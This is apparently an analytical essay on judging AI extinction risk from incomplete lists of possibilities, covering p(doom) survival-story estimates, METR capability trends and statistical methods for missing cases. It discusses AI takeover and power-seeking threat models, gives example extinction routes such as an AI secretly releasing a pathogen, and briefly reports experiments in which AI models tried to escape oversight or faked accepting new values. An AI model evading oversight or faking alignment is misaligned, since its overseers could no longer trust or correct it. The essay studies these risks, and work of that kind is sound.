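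Vermeer's advice on policy has the same gap. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, but opposes shutting AI down, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe to keep those benefits, but many would refuse a 10 percent risk. His team doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction were useful to policymakers and didn't produce one, so readers have to estimate the probability themselves to judge whether he is right to oppose a shutdown.

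People's estimates of the risk will depend heavily on where they started. Garfinkel notes that some people start near 50 percent and ask for evidence that AI won't kill everyone, while others, including himself, start low and wait for arguments to raise their estimate.

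## Do arguments for high risk and short timelines make the same mistake?

People who expect AI to kill everyone also commit exhaustive free association if they list every way they can think of for humanity to survive, find a flaw in each, and conclude that nothing can save us.

### "None of the plans will work"

Alignment researchers try to build AI systems whose goals are compatible with human survival. They have proposed many ways of doing this, and critics have found problems with all of them. The failure of these methods doesn't show that alignment is hopeless unless there are no others.

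Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about alignment, sometimes comes close to arguing this way. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he considers the hope that an AI too weak to be dangerous could still do something that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. He writes that nobody has named such an act because there isn't one. By itself, that would be an inference from a failed search, but he supports it by arguing that stopping every other AI project takes a lot of power, and that an AI with that much power isn't weak enough to be safe.

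If that reason is correct, it also rules out acts that nobody has thought of. It may not be correct, since an AI could be powerful in one narrow way and harmless in every other way. But a critic has to respond to the reason, not just object that the list is short.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, either. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the methods that turned out to work, they could probably build a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) in six months. His claim is that people won't find those methods in time, and his main reasons don't depend on a list of plans:

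- Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, so the first serious attempt has to work.
- Developers can only train and test an AI in situations where it can't yet kill everyone, and its good behavior there may not carry over to situations where it can.
- Training an AI to achieve something doesn't make it want that thing. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and people invented contraception.

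Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the claim further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their prediction is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. They want governments to stop companies from building it, so they think there is a way to survive. An argument that covers every method of a certain type can apply to methods nobody has proposed yet, as long as they really are of that type, much as a one-way hash can protect a password file against attacks nobody has thought of.

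These general reasons still need evidence. Natural selection is a single example, and it may be a poor guide to how developers train AI. Quintin Pope, for instance, thinks that systems trained on large amounts of text have become good at inferring what people intend. Suppose a reader thinks Yudkowsky's argument has a 70 percent chance of being sound, and that alignment has a 99 percent chance of failing if the argument is sound and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. By the rule that Ord and colleagues proposed, the reader should put the overall chance of failure at 81 percent, which is alarming but well below 99 percent.

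Other writers combine general reasons with rejected plans. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), for example, gives four reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. First, companies will design AI workers to help them against their competitors, so some systems will have goals that conflict with other people's. Second, AI systems will compete with people for resources and control, whatever their ultimate goals. Third, if an AI turned out to be indifferent to humanity and left, companies would build another that they could use. Only the fourth reason, that existing alignment techniques "do not inspire confidence", is about the failure of known plans.

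The second of those reasons is a version of the Problem of Power-Seeking, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk. Under certain assumptions, an advanced AI is likely to seek power as a means to whatever other goals it has. People can dispute those assumptions, but thinking of another alignment plan doesn't refute them.

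The fourth reason is weaker, but it is still some evidence. Suppose there was initially a 60 percent chance that people could find a workable method in time, and that, if they could, the research so far had a 20 percent chance of finding it. The failure to find one lowers the 60 percent to about 55. A century of failure in a large, mature field would be a much stronger reason for pessimism.

People also disagree about whether the search has failed. Alignment researchers still defend some of the methods that Yudkowsky has rejected, whereas two people looking for keys will agree when they have found them. A pessimist may see a method that works and not recognize it, like the person from the 11th century who sees a drawing of an air conditioner.

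### "Nothing is standing in the way"

Some people argue that AGI must be close because the obstacles they used to worry about are gone and they can't think of any more. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), calls this the "no blockers" intuition. He replies that a bridge stays up because somebody understood loads and steel well enough to design it, not because nobody can see anything that would make it fall. Someone who can't name a missing idea about intelligence may not know what building an AGI requires.

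Benson-Tilsen thinks that if AGI comes before people have made much more progress on alignment, everyone will die. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski, he says that too much of the work on existential risk helps only if AGI arrives within ten years. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI arriving in the next 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10 percent, and his median date was about 2075.

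Benson-Tilsen accepts that "I can't see a problem" is sometimes a good reason to expect success. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out to him that things that grow tend to keep growing unless something stops them, which is why farmers could breed better animals without understanding genetics. An engineer who has designed many similar gadgets can also assume that the next one will work unless they notice a problem. The animals' genes and the engineer's experience supply the missing details. Nobody has built AGI before, so Benson-Tilsen thinks there is no such source to draw on.

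A third case is a market in which many people are trying to do the same thing. If AGI is possible, one of them will presumably build it. But this argument assumes that they will discover whatever is missing, so it can't also show that nothing is missing.

Commenters offered several replies. One argued that evolution produced human intelligence by a slow and stupid process, so there can't be many hard obstacles, and language models show that people have already overcome some of them. This is a positive reason to expect few obstacles, because it limits their number without listing any. Benson-Tilsen answered that evolution's search was richer than it looks, and copying it would take either enormous computing power or new ideas.

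Another commenter pointed out that researchers had recently acquired many new components and hadn't had time to try most of the combinations, so further advances were likely even though nobody could say which ones. On this view, a lack of progress would become evidence only after people had experimented for some years and found nothing.

A critic of the bridge analogy compared AI companies to an architect who throws steel beams into a river until the pile sticks out of the water and people can drive across. Benson-Tilsen said this bridge would collapse under the first truck. But the critic hadn't claimed the bridge would be safe, and both of them were worried about an unsafe AGI.

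Benson-Tilsen's view has a similar weakness. Someone who can't see how current methods would lead to AGI has also searched and found nothing, and researchers often get methods to work before anyone can explain why they work. He also has more specific reasons for doubt, such as how much data language models need to learn a new concept. But he formed that view of the models in 2023, and they have improved a great deal since.

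### Evidence from what AI can already do

The case for short timelines can now rest on measured trends instead of a failure to think of obstacles. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best ones now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. If time horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027.

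This evidence comes from what the systems did, so it doesn't depend on anyone's list of possibilities. In the same way, the Moon's survival under cosmic rays is evidence even against dangers that nobody has thought of. If an unknown obstacle had already been holding AI back on these tasks, the trend should have slowed.

The trend itself seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, that would move any milestone by only about four months.

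But a person who predicts AGI from this trend still has to assume that the tasks cover everything AGI requires. They may leave out judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so other skills may improve more slowly.

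*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length is 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take about 18 months, so if the factor stayed constant, real work would be only that far behind the chart. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

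METR has also made a "no blockers" claim, based on a much better search than most. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method), and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

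That last conclusion comes from a failed search, but it is about a process that is already under way, and it covers only a year. It is closer to Kokotajlo's example of things that grow than to a claim that AGI needs no new ideas. The searchers also don't seem to have wanted this answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.)

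Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the search was, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some bottleneck will stop the acceleration within a year. If METR had a 60 percent chance of spotting such a bottleneck but didn't find one, the reader's estimate should fall to 29 percent. If METR's chance was only 20 percent, the estimate should fall to 44 percent.

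Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. This "naive extrapolation", as she calls it, starts from measured progress, but it also assumes that nothing will interrupt that progress, including bottlenecks that METR didn't look for.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises:

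1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

If both are true, AI destroys humanity, so humanity survives only if at least one is false. Either AI never becomes extremely powerful, or it does and humanity survives anyway. They define "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so in the first case AI can't destroy us. This division is complete by logic and definition, like the division of whole numbers into even and odd.

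They then divide each case in two, which gives four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

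These four stories are not logically exhaustive. A war could leave people alive but too poor to build advanced AI, even with no scientific barrier or ban. A powerful AI could also try to destroy humanity and fail, without anyone detecting the attempt. Cappelen and colleagues call the four stories the main paths to survival, and acknowledge that a reader could add an option for "other survival stories".

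To estimate p(doom), they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They define doom to include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of human autonomy, at any time in the next few thousand years. The first three columns below come from their examples. The last column adds a fifth story that they don't list, with a 20 percent chance of saving humanity if the other four fail.

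| | Chance that each story succeeds (technical, cultural, alignment, oversight) | p(doom) | p(doom) with a fifth story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 5% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 38.3% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 52% |

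Adding one missing story therefore lowers the pessimist's estimate from 66 to 52 percent, which matters but doesn't make the pessimist an optimist. The fifth story would need a success rate of more than 92 percent to bring that estimate below 5 percent. The philosophers' main conclusion, however, is only that p(doom) is significant, "at least 5%" for example. A moderate optimist who adds the fifth story gets exactly 5 percent, and one who adds a story slightly more likely to succeed gets less.

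The numbers for the four listed stories matter much more. The pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although both use the same list.

### What the critics added

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several commentaries on the paper. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, proposes a specific missing story. Suppose many superhuman AI systems exist, and many of them have bad goals and are outside human control. Humanity might still survive because any system that tried to take over would have to deal with the others. Dung notes that no single person has managed to destroy humanity, partly because individuals are too weak and large groups find it hard to cooperate on such a project.

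Dung doesn't think adding a catch-all story for every other way to survive would fix the problem, since nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it. Broadening the definition of oversight to include rival AI systems doesn't help either if the person estimating its chances never thinks about them. The students who judged the incomplete car tree had the same trouble with "all other problems".

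Dung concludes that multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails gives an upper bound on p(doom), because adding a missing story can only lower the result. The more usual method, which adds up the probabilities of the ways AI could destroy humanity, gives a lower bound, because adding a missing route can only raise the result. If the first method gives 52 percent and the second gives 8 percent, p(doom) should lie between them. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

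This is a good use for two incomplete lists, but the bounds hold only if people judge the listed items correctly. The car experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, because students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. Someone who looks at only four survival stories may also overrate them, which would make the "upper bound" too low, and someone who lists routes to destruction may overrate those, which would make the lower bound too high.

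In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AI systems as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering the obvious reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. They say there could be some other reason, but it would be strange.

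Bostock also uses a party as an example of a list people can trust. People know why friends don't turn up because they have seen it happen many times. Nobody has seen whether a species survives the arrival of a superhuman AI, so the analogy relies on experience that people don't have in this case.

It is also unclear how much the fifth story helps. Cappelen and colleagues point out that rival systems might fight rather than bargain, that the hostile ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even with friendly ones around, and that the friendly ones might be less capable.

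Another critic, Rory Svarc, disputed how likely one of the listed stories was. He argued that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as countries with conflicting goals usually don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, and people may not be able to deter a far more powerful AI. They also cited experiments in which AI models tried to escape oversight or pretended to have accepted new values. Those results are positive evidence that current methods at least sometimes fail, and they don't depend on a list of plans.

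Cappelen and colleagues' list also left out a way for things to go wrong, as well as a way for them to go right. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers a future in which competition with AI leaves people alive but permanently badly off. Cappelen and colleagues admit that their definition of doom doesn't cover this.

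### Low estimates built from many stages

Yudkowsky calls a related error, which makes probabilities too low, the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides a possible event into several stages, gives each one a reasonable-looking probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny number. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, which comes to about 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

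One surprising result doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating goes wrong for three reasons. First, people don't fully adjust the probabilities of later stages for success in the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived the first stage is probably stronger than he looked, so he may have an 80 percent chance at each of the other five, which would raise the total from 2 percent to 16. Second, people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 percent. Third, they forget that the event could happen without all the stages.

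That last error is leaving out a route to catastrophe. A forecaster might multiply the chances that AI becomes capable, develops bad goals, escapes control and then kills everyone. The product estimates the risk of that one sequence, but it omits the chance that a person uses an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe.

AI Survival Stories also multiplies probabilities, so similar errors can distort its estimate of p(doom) in either direction. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimate too high, while forgetting to adjust later probabilities for earlier failures may make it too low. If alignment has failed, for example, that may be because AI systems are hard to understand, which would also make oversight harder. Suppose someone gives alignment and oversight a 50 percent chance each, but oversight would succeed only 20 percent of the time after alignment had failed. The chance that both fail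 is then 40 percent rather than 25.

It can still be right to multiply the stages' probabilities. An event that requires six unlikely things to happen is very unlikely, and calling the argument a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't refute it. A critic has to say which stage was given too low a probability, or name another way the event could happen.

### Gaps in the basic case

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, looked for gaps in the general reasons for expecting disaster. Her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be very bad by human standards; and if so, the future will probably be very bad.

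She then describes how each step could fail. AI systems might pursue goals only loosely, as people often do, without reorganizing the world to achieve them. Their values might be close enough to ours that the result is still good. Greater intelligence might not give them a decisive advantage over people with their own tools and institutions. She also thinks the argument may prove too much, because it seems to apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that don't exactly match human values and can do things no individual can, yet they haven't destroyed the world.

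A defender of the basic case can answer that corporations consist of people and can't outthink everyone. But most of Grace's gaps are also survival stories, and several don't fit neatly into the four categories. An AI with loosely held goals might count as a case of alignment, but a reader who thinks of alignment as something researchers achieve could easily forget to include it. Dung described this problem, in which a category technically contains a possibility that nobody considered when estimating the category's probability.

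The gaps Grace identifies show that someone who finds the basic case convincing may have considered only the objections that came to mind, though they don't show that the risk is low. General reasons are better than a list of failed plans, but anyone relying on them still has to look for exceptions.

People who worry about AI can usually answer an objection with another argument. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn has argued that a large stock of arguments for doom proves little. One reason to agree is that people who have spent years looking for such arguments would probably have found many whether or not doom was likely. Another is that the arguments often share assumptions. If thirty independent arguments each had a 5 percent chance of being sound, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one was. But if all thirty depend on the assumption that AI systems will pursue goals relentlessly,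 and that assumption has a 10 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is sound is at most 10 percent.

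## How can a list of possibilities be made more trustworthy?

Dung improved the list of survival stories by naming a missing one, but this works only if somebody happens to think of the missing item. Other methods either change how people draw up the list or estimate how much it leaves out.

### Listing what people need

As Bostock described them, the superforecasters listed familiar disasters such as pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons. A commenter on Bostock's post proposed instead listing the conditions people need to live, such as a moderate temperature, farmland, clean water and breathable air, and asking whether an AI could take each away. For example, AI systems that earned money by trading could buy farmland and build data centers on it. It is hard to say whether they could ever outbid humanity for all the land, but someone working from a list of past disasters would probably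 not consider the possibility.

A list of needs is easier to complete because it comes from biology, which people understand much better than future technology. A new weapon doesn't give people a new need. Each need on the list also covers every way of depriving people of it, including ways nobody has thought of. "Breathable air" covers the superforecasting tournament's scenario in which an AI removes oxygen to stop metal from corroding, and "a moderate temperature" covers Bostock's overheated atmosphere.

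Even this list can have gaps. People could have food, water, air and mild weather and still die out if nobody could have children, because a species needs things that an individual doesn't. The list also needs an item for direct harm, such as infection and violence, and that item covers so many weapons that it is almost a catch-all. Like other lists about extinction, this one leaves out permanent tyranny.

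Someone who has completed the list still has to judge whether an AI could remove each condition, and may consider only the methods that come to mind. A physical limit sometimes avoids this problem because it applies to every method, including those no one has thought of. For example, the atmosphere contains roughly a million billion tons of oxygen, so any method of making the air unbreathable by removing oxygen has to absorb a large part of that.

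Chemical engineers use a similar approach, called a hazard and operability study, to look for dangers in a plant. A team goes through the design drawings section by section and asks what would happen if a pipe had no flow, too much, too little, or flow in the wrong direction. It does the same for temperature and pressure. The team can argue that its list of deviations is nearly complete because the drawings show every pipe and there are only a few ways a flow can go wrong.

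That argument doesn't cover dangers that the drawings leave out. A diagram of the five cooling systems at Browns Ferry could have shown them as separate without showing that their cables ran close together. The method is also harder to apply to advanced AI, because nobody has a drawing of all the ways such a system might interact with the world.

### Splitting the possibilities

Dividing the possibilities by a condition and its negation also gives a complete list, as with even and odd numbers. For example, if AI caused human extinction, the outcome was either intended by some person or AI or not intended at all, and people either could or couldn't still have stopped it when it began. These two distinctions give four categories, and every route to extinction by AI belongs in one of them.

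| | People could still have stopped it | People could no longer stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody intended extinction** | An AI secretly releases a pathogen | An AI that has already taken control hunts down the survivors |
| **Nobody intended extinction** | AI warning systems start a war by mistake | AI-run industry overheats the planet |

Filling in a table like this can reveal a category that someone has ignored. RAND's study concentrated on the top left, while Bostock's heating scenario belongs in the bottom right.

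Even a complete table can leave out many routes, because each category contains many besides the example, and people can still overlook most of them. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, makes this objection to attempts to divide up the future exhaustively. To judge how good or bad a category is, people have to imagine more specific scenarios inside it, so each category needs its own catch-all. Asking more questions makes the categories narrower, but ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, too many for anyone to think about carefully.

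Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes how scenario planners often build scenarios by combining extreme values of the few factors that most affect a decision. For future greenhouse gas emissions, two such factors are population and the direction of technological change. With a good computer model, software can generate up to millions of scenarios and sort them into groups that people can understand.

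Planners hope that anything people discover later will fall between the extreme scenarios and won't change the decision. This doesn't work if the planners left out an important factor, and a computer can't generate a scenario that depends on something missing from its model.

### Estimating what is missing

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a group makes 100 suggestions of routes to extinction, many of them repeats, and 12 of the routes come up only once. The Good–Turing method then estimates that about 12 percent of further suggestions would be new.

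To see why, we can set aside each suggestion in turn and check whether the other 99 include the same route. They won't for 12 of the 100 suggestions, whose routes came up only once. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, note that Good showed this estimate to be nearly unbiased, meaning that its average error is close to zero.

Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* gives the example of someone who logs the first thousand birds seen in a garden, 58 of them blackbirds. Using each species' share of the log as its probability, such as 5.8 percent for blackbirds, would leave no probability for species missing from the log, such as nightingales, which may visit occasionally. The probabilities of the logged species must therefore add up to slightly less than 100 percent. Likewise, people who add a catch-all to a list of causes have to take its probability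 from the causes they have named.

The 12 percent describes the next suggestions, not how many routes are missing. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* shows how hard it is to estimate the number missing from a figure like this. It draws 100 numbers at random from 1 to 1,000 and uses the method to estimate how many different numbers there are. Five attempts gave estimates between 575 and 2,450, averaging 1,168. The 12 percent also isn't a share of the risk, because a rarely suggested route could be more likely than all the popular ones.

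Another method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team lists 20 routes, another lists 15, and 10 routes are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all routes, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing.

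This assumes that a route on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's list. In practice, some routes are easier for everyone to think of. Suppose each team has a 90 percent chance of listing each of 20 obvious routes and a 10 percent chance of listing each of 40 obscure ones. Each team will list about 22 routes, and about 17 of them will be on both lists. The method estimates that there are about 29 routes and that the teams have missed only two, when they have actually missed about 33.

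The Oklahoma participants tended to miss the same majors, so teams listing AI risks probably miss some of the same risks too. Shared gaps also weaken the Good–Turing estimate. If everyone in the group has read the same books, few routes will come up only once, and the method will predict few new ones. That prediction may be right for other people who have read those books but wrong for a chemist or a shipping manager. Comparing teams with different training is more informative. But if the teams deliberately divide the subject between them, their lists will overlap less for that reason alone, and the capture–recapture estimate will be too high.

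Neither method can show whether a missing route would work. Five missing routes might all be hopeless, or one of them might work when none of the listed routes would.

### Giving the unknown a number

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how likely various risks are to cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He gives AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. He also gives 1 in 30 to "unforeseen" risks from human activity. By these estimates, dangers nobody has identified are together about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe.

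A separate entry for unlisted possibilities lets other people see and dispute the number given to them. That number can still be wrong, as it was when the students who saw the short car tree gave too little to "all other problems". Ord's entry covers only new kinds of danger. Unknown ways for AI to cause a catastrophe belong in his estimate for AI, so a forecast of AI risk needs its own catch-all.

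Ord says his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the unforeseen risks anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. One reader thought even that range was too narrow for such a subject. Another argued that the central estimate, about 3 percent, was too high. If unforeseen dangers were that likely to kill everyone, this reader would expect smaller disasters, which killed perhaps a tenth of humanity, to be much more frequent, but we don't see them. This check is useful because it doesn't require anyone to name the dangers, but it is weaker for dangers that only future technology could create, which have not yet had a chance to cause smaller disasters.

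Philosophers call the underlying problem "unawareness" or "limited awareness". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that means "every other way the world might be", because nobody can grasp the full set of possibilities. They accept a more modest catch-all for whatever a particular person suspects they have left out. People have reason to suspect this when a situation is new, or is as complicated as past situations in which they overlooked something, and a radical new technology is usually both.

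The main example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A government might like the plan in every scenario its advisers can describe and still sensibly reject it. Suppose those scenarios have a combined probability of 90 percent and an average benefit of 10 units, which contributes 9 units to the plan's expected value. The other 10 percent is for outcomes nobody has described. If those outcomes would do more than 90 units of harm on average, the plan's expected value is negative. The calculation shows what the government has to believe about the unknown outcomes to reject the plan, but not whether that belief is correct.

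Many philosophers share Dung's doubt that anyone can choose such a number well, because you can't compare a hypothesis with the evidence without knowing what the hypothesis is. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can know useful things about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds you can think of are novels and poetry, you have good reason to expect something else, though you can't say what. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may give a high probability to "a theory nobody has formulated yet".

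In both examples, the number comes from evidence about the friend or about past theories. Forecasters could likewise look at how often earlier lists of a technology's dangers missed the ones that mattered. That would give them a starting point, but they would still have to decide which technologies resemble AI.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about unawareness for effective altruists, thinks evidence of this kind is too weak to support a precise number. People notice the possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, not a random sample, and people who want to act may notice mostly reasons to act. Suppose someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds realizes that public sympathy for AI could help a hostile AI take over. Whether they should expect the effects they still haven't noticed to be mostly bad as well depends on how they came to notice this one, which they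 can't describe precisely.

DiGiovanni therefore recommends using a range of probabilities and preferring one action to another only if it is better across the whole range. He concludes that someone who gives equal weight to everyone affected, however distant in space and time, has no justification on those grounds for preferring any action to any other. The probability of human extinction by 2100 is a much narrower question, but it can raise the same problem. If the listed routes have a combined probability of 1 percent and the catch-all could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, the total is between 1.1 and 11 percent, assuming the routes exclude one another. A forecaster who reports 3 percent has chosen a point in that range and should explain to readers how they chose it.

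Forecasters can sometimes make the catch-all smaller by asking a narrower question. A commenter on Bostock's post suggested replacing "What's your p(doom)?" with questions that specify the outcome, the period and the cause. A question about the chance that AI escapes human control and causes extinction this century covers fewer routes to disaster, so there are fewer to overlook. But its answer is not an estimate of the total risk.

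### Unknown benefits

Lists leave out good outcomes as well as bad ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. The people who chose it over imported coal didn't know that burning coal warms the planet, so they missed one of the best reasons for their decision.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that we shouldn't assume unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out, because not knowing which is larger is different from knowing that they are equal. He adds that discovering one new effect should change our expectations about the others, which would upset any exact balance.

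The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who argue about AI risk focus too much on harms. He writes that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also warns that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is much easier to describe than how a complicated society holds together.

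He wants development to continue. He thinks the stability Americans are used to will end anyway, so they can't choose to keep things as they are. AI could at least bring large benefits, including help with other existential risks.

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He also considers what else Cowen might mean, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

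Cowen might mean that things rarely wipe out humanity, so people should keep their estimate of the risk low until they have strong evidence. But nobody has a record of what such starships do. For AI, Alexander thinks people can pick whichever record suits them, that of past inventions or that of human species that more intelligent ones replaced.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has about a 1 percent chance. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated risk from the starship by inventing more stories about what the aliens want. Long lists of dangers have the opposite problem, because adding routes to catastrophe can inflate the estimated risk.

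Or he might mean that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it is real. Alexander compares this to the early coronavirus pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that ignorance alone can't justify a low probability. But he also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. The results of that rule depend on how the possibilities are worded, as they do when every listed option gets an equal share. Someone totally uncertain about AI would have to give 50 percent each to "AI causes extinction", "AI causes a permanent tyranny" and "AI makes everyone rich and free", although at most one of these can be true.

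None of Alexander's readings includes Cowen's claim that people can't keep things as they are. That claim concerns whether to build AI, not how likely AI is to kill everyone. Suppose AI had a 3 percent chance of causing extinction but lowered the chance of extinction from other causes from 5 to 1 percent. Building it would lower the total risk from 5 to about 4 percent. Cowen would need something like these numbers to show that the benefits are large enough, but he doesn't offer any.

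His warning about pessimism is also useful to people who disagree with his conclusion. If harms are easier to imagine than safeguards, someone who lists ways AI could cause extinction should also spend some time listing ways people could prevent it.

### What accuser and accused should do

Bostock says that people who seem to be relying on exhaustive free association should first worry that they really are. Bostock's preferred defense is to rebuild the argument by turning it into a set of assumptions, looking for a general principle behind it, or examining specific cases.

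Suppose someone says AI won't cause extinction because no route they can think of would work. They could instead state an assumption, such as that AI systems will need human maintenance for the next thirty years, or defend the principle that an attacker who has to find people one by one will never find everyone. Either claim may be false, but other people can test it without guessing what is missing from a list. Examining specific cases can also change the arguer's mind, as happened when RAND's team studied climate change and found a real threat.

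"Your list might be incomplete" is true of almost every list, including good ones, so it isn't enough to defeat an argument. A fair critic also gives a reason to think that the list misses much of the probability. They might name a workable route that isn't on it, show that a second team's list hardly overlaps with it, point to similar lists that left out what mattered, or show that an opponent is looking for gaps in it.

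Bostock's less demanding option is to mutter that the argument seems to depend on exhaustive free association and come back to it later if there is time. This is a sensible way to decide what to read, because nobody can investigate every argument. But someone who hasn't yet come back to the argument has no grounds to tell others it fails, and should still treat the unsuccessful search for other possibilities as some evidence.
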